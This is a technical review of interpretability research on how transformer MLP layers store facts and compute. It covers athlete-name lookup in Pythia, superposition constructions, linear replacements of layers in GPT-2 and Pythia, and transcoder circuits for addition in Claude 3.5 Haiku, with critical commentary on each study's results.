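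The most detailed test asked whether the neurons that write the sport also compute the AND. For a neuron's response E to a first name A and a last name B, the researchers defined the non-linear excess as

E(A and B) − E(B only) − E(A only) + E(neither)

The excess is 0 for a linear response, 1 for an ideal AND and −1 for an ideal OR. Comparing the excess before and after GELU shows whether the neuron creates the AND or receives one that earlier layers have computed. The AND neuron from the first section, with pre-activation 4(a + b) − 6, creates the AND itself, because its excess is 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0 before GELU and 1.95 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 2.05 after it.

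In Pythia 2.8B, the GELUs of the neurons that write directly to head 20 accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total excess, so most of the combining must happen earlier, and the later neurons pass on or strengthen the result. The researchers warn that this experiment involved many subjective choices, although the result was robust to them. Together, the three tests are good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, but they don't rule out that some neurons work this way for some facts.

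### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The second hypothesis is hash and lookup. In computer science, a hash function turns even similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Similarly, the first few MLP layers would turn each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, including names that share a token with it. Later neurons would then use this vector to look up facts about the person. A neuron could detect every baseball player if its input weights were the sum of the players' hashed vectors, and it would no longer respond to people who share only a first or last name with a player. Different neurons could also look up different facts, as the Michael Jordan experiment suggests.

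The evidence for pure hashing is mixed. Pure hashing doesn't depend on meaning, so a probe should find no information about the sport until the lookup begins. But a probe trained on the two name vectors alone reached 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly over the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, a difference that pure hashing would not produce.

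Google DeepMind took pairs of real athletes, swapped their last names, and compared the average MLP output for the real pair with the average for the swapped pair. A linear layer would give identical averages. In most layers, the distance between the two averages was 60 to 70% of the distance between the averages for unrelated names. The trained layers also broke the linear structure more than randomly initialized ones did.

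One readable neuron, neuron 6045 in layer 5, responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a signal that is already present, because its input and output weights point in similar directions. But removing the directions associated with that signal from its input weights lowered the 89% only to 83%. The neuron also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia. So we can describe one of the neurons that contribute to the answer, but we still don't know how the model first distinguishes baseball players from other athletes.

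### Why they could not explain the neurons

Nanda and colleagues did not find a set of neurons whose individual computations add up to the lookup. They rejected the strong forms of both hypotheses. A weaker version, in which layers partly hash and partly look up, fits the results but makes few testable predictions.

The researchers suspect there may be little structure to find. When a model adds numbers, there are intermediate results to look for, such as the units digit. When it recalls a memorized fact, the only obvious intermediate results are the names themselves and an increasingly accurate version of the answer. There is no particular reason for training to organize the rest in a way that people can describe. The researchers also trained small networks to memorize arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and found these networks no easier to interpret, even with full knowledge of the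 training data.

The size of the circuit makes this worse, because its five layers have 51,200 neurons. Explaining a property that is spread over a layer requires, in principle, understanding all of the layer's neurons, while one that corresponds to a single neuron can be explained without the others. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a table that assigns a vector to each name, and studying how later layers use that vector. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and favoured other approaches to interpretability.

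This conclusion is reasonable, but the study cannot show that the lookup is unreadable. The sports of 1,500 athletes amount to at most about 2,400 bits (1,500 × log₂ 3), while the five layers have about 262 million weights, which also serve many other purposes, so many mechanisms could produce the same 1,500 answers.

### Twenty-one ANDs with seven neurons

Sharing neurons between facts requires more than storing features in superposition, that is, as overlapping directions. The layer has to compute with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that this is possible for a task that resembles the lookup. The input consists of m features, each absent (0) or present (1), and later layers should be able to read the AND of any pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The obvious solution gives each one its own neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1).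 Hänni and colleagues instead let each neuron read a random subset of the features and compute

ReLU(number of active features in the subset − 1)

To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons that read both.

A small example uses a regular arrangement instead of a random one. Seven features, A to G, form 21 pairs. Each of the seven neurons reads four features, which form six pairs, and exactly two neurons read each pair.

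| Neuron | Reads | Activation if A and B are active | Activation if A, B and C are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, E, F, G | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, F, G | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, E, G | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C, F | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | B, C, D, G | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A, C, D, E | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | B, D, E, F | 0 | 0 |

The AND of A and B is the average of neurons 3 and 4, which is 1 when only A and B are active. For the same input, the AND of A and C, which is the average of neurons 4 and 6, is 0.5. It should be 0, but neuron 4 responds to B just as it would to C. Every other false AND is either 0 or 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.75, all 21 ANDs are correct as long as no more than two features are active.

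With A, B and C active, the three true ANDs come out as 1.5. But six false ones, including the AND of A and F, now reach 1 and would pass the same cutoff, so the inputs have to be sparse.

Neuron 3 is active for six pairs, so identifying which pair is present requires comparing this neuron with the others. The three neurons that detect "social security" also have to be read together.

### How the errors stay small

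In a larger layer, each AND is an average over more neurons, and an unrelated active feature affects only a few of them. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons for 1,000 features, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%. The features form 499,500 pairs, about 50 per neuron, and an average of 25 neurons read both features in a given pair. If three features are active, a true AND averages about 1.05. A false AND with one active feature averages about 0.10, because each of the other two active features reaches 5% of its neurons. If 100 features were active, a typical neuron would read five of them and output about 4 regardless of the pair, and the averages would be useless.

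These are typical errors, and some unlucky pairs would do much worse. To guarantee that every pair works, Hänni and colleagues set the probability to

p = log²(m) / √d

where d is the number of neurons. A given pair then has about d·p² = log⁴(m) neurons, however wide the layer is. A given third feature reaches only the fraction p of them, and p shrinks as 1/√d. To halve the error, one therefore needs about four times as many neurons. Their theorems cover three cases, where m is the number of features, at most s of them are active, and ε is the largest error allowed:

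| Task | Neurons per layer, up to powers of log m |
|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, each feature on its own input | 1/ε² |
| All pairwise ANDs, features in superposition at the input | √m/ε² |
| A deep circuit with m signals per layer | m^(2/3) · s² |

In the first two rows, s is a fixed number. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the second task too, but the theorem gives √m. The result in the last row requires extra layers that reduce the accumulated errors before they grow too large, and it holds for all but a negligible share of the sparse inputs.

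At realistic sizes, the logarithms outweigh the favorable growth rates. With m = 1,000 and p = 5%, the formula for p, taken with natural logarithms, gives about 910,000 neurons, more than one for each pair. The scheme saves neurons only when m is much larger or some pairs are allowed to fail. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves the first lower bounds, which limit how far any such scheme can compress a computation.

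Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable. This gives some support to the hashing idea, since a random first stage could provide combinations of names and a later stage could select the useful ones. It also means that a probe can read "Michael AND Jordan" from a layer even if the model never uses that combination. The same caution applies to features found with sparse autoencoders.

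### Fitting whole circuits into one network

Retrieving a fact may take more than one AND, and the athlete lookup runs over several layers. In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend the framework from single gates to many small networks inside a large one. In their account, the number of small networks that fit is limited by parameters rather than neurons. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, and a small circuit with ten neurons per layer needs 100 weights per layer. The limit is therefore 10,000 such circuits, whereas only 100 would fit if each needed its own neurons.

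Their calculation for several layers was wrong. Each circuit adds noise to the others, and in the original construction this noise grows too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) changes the construction to fix this. According to a note added to the Apollo Research post in August 2025, the errors don't change its main conceptual conclusions very much.

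*Rotations in Superposition* tests superposition with hand-written weights, putting small circuits into one larger network. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector, but only under a certain condition. According to a comment on the post, the updated framework works when T·(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d their width and D the width of the large network. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, that allows fewer than 40 circuits, while 100 would fit if each had its own neurons. By this criterion, superposition fits more circuits than separate neurons would only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. According to the comment, networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition.

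### Do trained models store facts this way?

None of these constructions came from a trained language model. They show that a layer could hold more facts than it has neurons and explain why its neurons would then be hard to read, but a trained model might work quite differently. The simplest construction, in which one layer combines the inputs and everything can be read from its output, is close to the single-step hypothesis that failed in Pythia 2.8B. A version with several layers would fit the athlete results better, but nobody has identified one in the weights.

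Another reason for doubt is that *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small model of the pairwise AND task, whereas in the construction by Hänni and colleagues each neuron reads only a small share of the features. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework may not match real networks, where features may have more than two values, many may not be sparse, and later layers may read them in nonlinear ways. They add that the whole approach "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

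In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write that the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear. They start from a chosen set of facts instead of from the gates, and construct MLP layers that store those facts. According to Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), transformers can learn to use these layers, which for some choices of input and output vectors come within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum of F·log F bits for F facts.

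Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) presents a simpler construction that returns to the idea of keys and values. Let h(q) be the vector of neuron activations for an input q. If the output matrix is the sum of v_i·h(k_i)ᵀ over all stored pairs of a key k_i and a value v_i, the layer computes

W_out · h(q) = Σ_i (h(k_i)·h(q)) · v_i

The layer compares the input q with every stored key and adds up the values, weighted by similarity. If q matches a stored key, the similarity to that key is large, the others are small, and the sum is close to the correct value. Each key is a pattern of activations across the whole layer, whereas in the reading by Geva and colleagues it belongs to one neuron. The number of facts can therefore exceed the number of neurons, and ablating one neuron slightly disturbs many facts.

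The most concrete observation from trained models is about recognizing a person or thing, which is a simpler step than retrieving facts about it. A comment on *Rotations in Superposition* cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that represent whether a model recognizes a person or thing and that control whether it looks up facts. According to the comment, a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small does the recognizing. This resembles the difference between known and unknown names in Pythia's early layers. A neuron that detects known names is easy to describe, but it does not contain the facts that the model then retrieves.

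## Replacing MLP layers with linear maps in GPT-2 and Pythia

Replacing an MLP layer with the best available matrix is one way to measure how much a trained model relies on that layer's nonlinearity. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a single layer often raises perplexity by only about 2%. But the damage grows quickly when several layers are replaced at once, and in other models, replacing certain layers ruins the model's predictions. Even where the average damage is small, the nonlinearity may matter a great deal for a few tokens.

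### One layer at a time

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a preprint by a single author, Balogh tested six models. For each layer, he recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and looked for the matrix A and vector c that minimize

Σ_i ‖MLP(x_i) − (A·x_i + c)‖²

with a small penalty on large weights. He then ran the model on other text with A·x + c in place of the layer and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The fitted matrix is not the product W_out·W_in that remains when GELU is deleted, because it also imitates GELU's average effect.

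| Model | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

A 1.6% rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of 0.016 in average loss, and a 513% rise corresponds to an increase of 1.81. The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out layer 0, where Balogh calls the effect of replacement catastrophic but gives no number. He also writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but his results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this.

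Balogh suspects that Pythia's layers are harder to replace because of how the blocks are built, though he did not test this. In GPT-2, the MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added its output, while in Pythia the MLP and attention receive the same input, which may leave more of the nonlinear computation to the MLP. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, another single-author preprint, argues that the difference is learned and not architectural, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same size and activation function but differ greatly in how well linear maps approximate their MLP layers. In layer 1, for example, the best linear map explains 95% of the variance of the output in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia. But the two models also differ in how attention and the MLP are arranged, so the comparison can't rule out Balogh's explanation.

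### A cheap replacement does not make a layer linear

The rise in perplexity depends both on how well the matrix imitates the layer and on how much the model relies on the layer's output. If a layer adds little to the residual stream, even a poor imitation raises perplexity only slightly. Deleting the layer would provide a baseline. Balogh doesn't report this for the six models, but *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports that deleting the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by only 16.9%. If the last layer of GPT-2 Medium matters about as much, a matrix that raises perplexity by 12.3% recovers only about a quarter of what the layer contributes.

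Earlier claims of near-linearity had a similar problem. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found an almost perfect linear relationship between the vectors of successive layers, with a similarity score of 0.99, but the score fell when they removed the part of the stream that each block passes on unchanged. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to BERT's MLP layers themselves and left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) made the narrower claim that, for one relation, such as the instrument a musician plays, a single linear map can approximate how a model gets from the subject to the answer.

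*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* measures both how well a linear map reproduces an MLP layer's output and how much replacing the layer with that map harms the model. The two measures often diverge. In layer 0 of llama-160m, a linear map explains 96% of the variance, yet replacing the layer with it raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. A high score can also hide a poor fit on many output coordinates. In layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, the linear map explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median output coordinate, because a single direction dominates the total. In layer 8, a linear map explains only 22% of the total variance.

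Average loss can also hide rare but important computations. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on a layer's nonlinearity, as the name of a sport might when it follows an athlete's name, and that replacing the layer with a matrix raises the loss on those tokens by 3. Average loss then rises by 0.015 and perplexity by 1.5%, which is close to the smallest increase from replacing any single layer in GPT-2 Medium.

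### A gate that chooses at each position

Balogh also trained a gate that decides at each token position whether to use the matrix or the full layer. The simplest version computes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

from the layer's input x and chooses the matrix when p is above 0.5. To train it, he calculated the cost of the matrix at each position,

δ = loss with the matrix − loss with the full layer

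and labelled the half of the positions with the lowest δ as safe. In GPT-2, the gates sent 25 to 56% of positions to the matrix and raised perplexity by less than 1%.

Yet the gates were poor at recognizing safe positions. Their AUC, the probability that a gate ranks a random safe position above a random unsafe one, was 0.54 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. The gates work anyway because the matrix does most of its harm at a small share of positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003, but at the worst 5% of positions it is above 0.45, so the matrix lowers the probability of the correct token there by more than a third.

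When replacing a layer does little harm at most positions, a gate can do well without choosing positions carefully. Replacing layer 8 at every position raises perplexity by 1.6%, so replacing it at a random 40% of positions should raise it by about 0.6%. At four of the 23 layers, the gated model had slightly lower perplexity than the original, by at most 0.10%. Balogh reads this as a sign that the full layers overfit. But 0.10% is only 0.001 in average loss, and he picked the best of four gates for each layer, so chance could explain the improvement.

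Balogh then asked what makes a position need the nonlinearity, and concluded that it depends on the context and not on the token. Being a function word such as "the" was almost uncorrelated with δ, although the gates had at first seemed to separate function words from content words. Thirteen properties of the token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in δ at the three layers he checked. He also listed 221 tokens with an average δ above 0.05 in layer 12. Of the 149 he found again in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 were still above 0.05, and for 40 the matrix now did better than the full layer.

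There is better evidence that the token is a poor guide than that context is a good one. Balogh trained one gate on the token's embedding alone and another on everything that earlier layers had added to it. In layer 23, the context gate did better, with an AUC of 0.605 compared with 0.567, but in layers 1 and 12 the difference was less than 0.01. A third gate, based on "token type", which he doesn't explain, reached 0.607 in layer 23. Some of the instability in his token list is probably noise, because a token needed only ten observations to qualify, and a single position with a δ of 0.5 could put it on the list.

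### Replacing several layers

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of MLP layers 4 to 15 with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases were independent, replacing all twelve layers would raise it by at most 34%. In Balogh's experiment, it rose by 246%. Balogh fitted the matrices to inputs from the intact model, but each replacement changes the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up.

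Further training repairs some of the damage. Balogh replaced the layers one by one from the middle outwards and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. The model matched its original perplexity with five layers replaced, but its perplexity was 71.9% higher with twelve replaced. In a longer experiment, he replaced layers 10 to 13, trained on more Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned the intact model as a control.

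| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Four matrices, no further training | +17.9% |
| Four matrices, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four matrices, longer training | −13.5% |
| Original layers, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Matrices and original layers, mixed by trained gates | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, the control, gave more than the 10.2% improvement, and it still did better when the version with four matrices was trained for longer. This undermines Balogh's claim that the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". Only the gated version beat the control, and it keeps the nonlinear layers and adds the matrices and gates to them. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra parameters, and Balogh reports no repeated runs. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* includes a similar control for three layers in two models. In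 each case, the original layer improved more than any smaller replacement that received the same fine-tuning.

The version with four matrices also did much worse on LAMBADA, a test set of passages from fiction, where its perplexity after fine-tuning on Wikipedia was 38.6% above the original model's. The matrices themselves are a more likely cause than the fine-tuning, to which Balogh attributes the result, because perplexity was already 36.7% higher before any fine-tuning. The matrices were fitted to Wikipedia text and apparently approximate the layers less well on fiction.

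### Twenty-seven readable neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small neuron by neuron. He ranked positions by how far the layer's output was from its best linear approximation. Neuron 2123 was active at 0.4% of positions in the most linear quarter, but at 80.7% of those in the most nonlinear 5%. Seven other neurons showed the opposite pattern. They were active on most ordinary text, and neuron 2123 was rarely active at the same time as any of them.

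A follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), assigns a readable role to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and classifies the other 3,045 as "entangled".

| Group | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Change in perplexity when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | raise common words such as "the" and "in" | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | +1.3% |
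| Specialists | 5 | detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| Consensus | 7 | respond to different properties of ordinary text | not reported |

Zeroing the first three groups together raised perplexity by 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for deleting the whole layer. Neuron 2123 belongs to the core group, and removing it alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh therefore describes it as an indicator rather than a switch. It helps predict when the layer's output will be far from linear, but we can't learn from it what the thousands of other neurons compute at those positions.

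Balogh also claims that the layer is counterproductive when at least five of the seven consensus neurons are active, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct next token. With all seven active, it lowers this probability by 0.020. Yet in the earlier paper, deleting the layer at such positions raised perplexity by 10.1%.

Both results can be true. Suppose the layer lowers the correct token's probability from 0.80 to 0.75 at one position and raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 at another. The average probability falls by 0.020, but the average loss, which the model was trained to minimize, improves by 0.31, because the change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

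The two papers also differ on how often neuron 2123 is active. With a threshold of 0.1, it is active on 11.3% of tokens in the first paper and 70.9% in the second. Part of the gap may come from the second paper's use of absolute values. Pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25 then count as active, because GELU's output there is below −0.1. But absolute values can't explain why 6.2% of activations exceed 1.0 in the first paper and 11.3% in the second.

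It is also unclear whether larger models have similar neurons. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large by checking neurons with the same indices, but there is no reason to expect neuron 2123 in one model to correspond to neuron 2123 in another.

### Polynomials derived from the weights

A linear map can also be calculated from the weights instead of being fitted to recorded activations. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, do this by assuming that the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. Every pre-activation z_i is then normally distributed too, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

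Cov(g(z_i), x) = E[g′(z_i)] · Cov(z_i, x)

where g is the activation function, g′ its slope and E the average over inputs. Putting this into the standard least-squares formula gives the best linear map:

A = W_out · D · W_in

The matrix D is diagonal, with one entry E[g′(z_i)] per neuron. So the best linear map replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line whose slope is the function's average slope. For a ReLU neuron, this slope is the probability that z_i is positive.

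A quadratic approximation adds terms to the linear map for the products of all pairs of input coordinates. Belrose and Rigg reduce the integrals needed to compute it to integrals over a single pre-activation. These have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU.

For a GELU neuron whose pre-activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the line captures 72% of the variance in the activation, and adding a squared term raises this to 98%. These figures don't apply to combinations of neurons. In the earlier example of two GELU neurons with opposite input weights, a line fits the difference between their activations exactly but captures none of the variance in their sum, which is symmetric around zero. Nonlinear effects therefore cancel only for some output weights, which is a problem for Balogh's suggestion that MLP layers are close to linear because small nonlinear effects average out over thousands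 of neurons.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The linear approximation got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs at the end of training. They measured this on artificial data that imitated the digit images. The exact quadratic formula took too much computation for that data, so they started from the solution for a simpler distribution and trained the coefficients further.

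The linear approximation also identified directions that the real network depends on. Removing four of them from the images reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten of the 784 dimensions reduced it nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits.

Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work, and simpler polynomial fits have done badly on them. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* added a rank-16 quadratic term to the best linear map in 36 layers of three models. The median gain was less than 1% of the variance, and the largest was 13%. Balogh fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to what the linear map leaves unexplained in GPT-2 Small, using the most nonlinear tenth of the tokens. These polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11.

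Balogh concludes that the neurons act as on/off switches and do not approximate a smooth function. As evidence, he reports that the on/off states of eight neurons predict with 79.2% accuracy whether a position is in the most nonlinear quarter, slightly better than the neurons' full activations do. But always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time.

The poor fits don't rule out a smooth function either, because both studies restricted their polynomials heavily. Balogh first reduced the input to 50 dimensions, but a complete polynomial of degree 7 still has 264 million terms, far too many to fit to 100,000 tokens. He doesn't say which terms he kept. A complete quadratic for one layer of GPT-2 Small would need about 227 million coefficients, 48 times the number of weights in the layer.

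## Transcoders and the addition features of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Replacing an MLP layer with a matrix makes it simple enough to analyse, but loses whatever the layer does nonlinearly. A transcoder is a much wider replacement layer that keeps a nonlinear function, and only a few of its neurons are active on any one token. Most of these neurons are easy to label, and their weights show how they affect one another. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to split two-digit addition in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku into steps that a person can follow. But these steps describe what the transcoders compute, and nobody has explained how the model's own neurons produce the same result.

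### Why a sparse autoencoder is not enough

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of dictionary in which Andrylie and colleagues found language features, rewrites a vector of activations y in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc·y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers train the SAE to keep ŷ close to y with as little total activation as possible, so most features are inactive on most tokens.

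If y is the output of an MLP layer, the SAE describes what the layer wrote to the residual stream. Neither formula includes the layer's input x, so a researcher who wants to know what in x activated a feature has to go back through the layer itself. The feature's activation depends on a projection of y, which is again a sum over thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of neurons, so a researcher can't drop most of the terms.

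Measuring a connection between features on one input doesn't show how strong it is on others, because the strength of a connection through a nonlinear neuron depends on what else the neuron receives. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames before the layer activates some feature after it on one input. A feature for English surnames might also activate it, and the Polish feature might not activate it on other inputs. In the AND neuron with pre-activation 4(a + b) − 6, switching on property a changes the output by −0.05 if b is absent and by 2.00 if b is present. The average, 0.98, is wrong in both cases.

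### A wide layer with few active neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues instead trained a new layer to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z(x) + b_dec

The training loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σ_i z_i(x)

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's. The second penalizes activation, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. A transcoder has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer with ReLU neurons. Researchers call its neurons features because they hope each one has a meaning. Feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d_i, which it adds to the output.

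With a transcoder in place of each MLP layer, the connection between two features is easy to calculate. A feature i in an early layer adds z_i(x)·d_i to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer reads the stream with e_j, so its pre-activation receives

z_i(x) · (d_i·e_j)

Only the first factor, the activation, depends on the input. If d_i·e_j is 0.5 and the Polish surname feature has an activation of 3, the feature contributes 1.5 to the later feature. In a text without Polish surnames it contributes nothing, but the connection is still 0.5. When the information passes through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues insert the head's matrix between the two vectors and treat the attention pattern as fixed.

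The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

To test how much this method reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features respond to without looking at any text that activates them. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they traced the input back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the activating texts confirmed this.

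Transcoder features also seem to be about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. With similar numbers of active features, transcoders raised the model's loss no more than SAEs did, and sometimes less. This comparison slightly favours transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used the same one for SAEs.

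### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat a step over several layers. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used one transcoder per layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a chain of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. To shorten such chains, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

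a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^ℓ′

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and returns 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

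with one term for each feature. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strongly active feature even stronger costs almost nothing, while activating another feature does.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5%. When this second transcoder replaced all of the research model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

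A replacement that changes half of these predictions is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the real and the reconstructed MLP output as a constant, called an error node, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the real run. The corrected version matches the model's output on that prompt exactly, by construction.

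The researchers draw an attribution graph from this version. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activation of the earlier node times the connection weight, and the strengths of the edges that lead into a feature add up to its pre-activation. The complete graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

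The graphs show which information the attention heads move, but not why they move it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method from Anthropic that also explains attention patterns in terms of features.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when given "calc: 36+59=". To label the features involved, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot shows the feature's complete response on these inputs.

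The attribution graph contains parallel paths. One of them tracks the approximate size of the numbers and another tracks their last digits:

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each number | about 30; about 59 | ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Lookup features | about 36 plus about 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Features of the sum | about 92 | ends in 5 |

Another path has intermediate precision. The paths combine in features for sums that end in 95, which raise the score of the correct answer. Neither the size path nor the last-digit path has to determine the sum alone. If the size path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate that ends in 5. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the last digits, because the size path already works with the whole numbers.

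This agrees with the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama's neurons and adds a step they could not trace, from properties of the two numbers to properties of their sum. In the transcoder, the lookup features perform this step. Ameisen and colleagues explain why something like them has to exist, using the same argument as for the names Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. A feature that takes the two numbers directly as input and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect in one step that the sum is 5. A feature for a single pair of last digits doesn't have this problem, and a later feature for sums ending in 5 can combine the outputs of the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

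To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features in the real model to the negative of their normal values, with attention patterns fixed:

| Reversed features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| first number ends in 6 | changes from 95 to 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | changes from 95 to 91 |
| lookup for 6 plus 9 | spreads over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | spreads over a wider range |

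Reversing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, the second row should be 92, from 6 plus 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

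The experiments test less than they seem to, because with attention fixed, a feature's direct connections to other features are linear, so reversing it almost has to affect them. The more informative result is that the effects continued along the rest of the path. But to change an answer, researchers often have to reverse features instead of just switching them off, which suggests that the features capture only part of what the model does.

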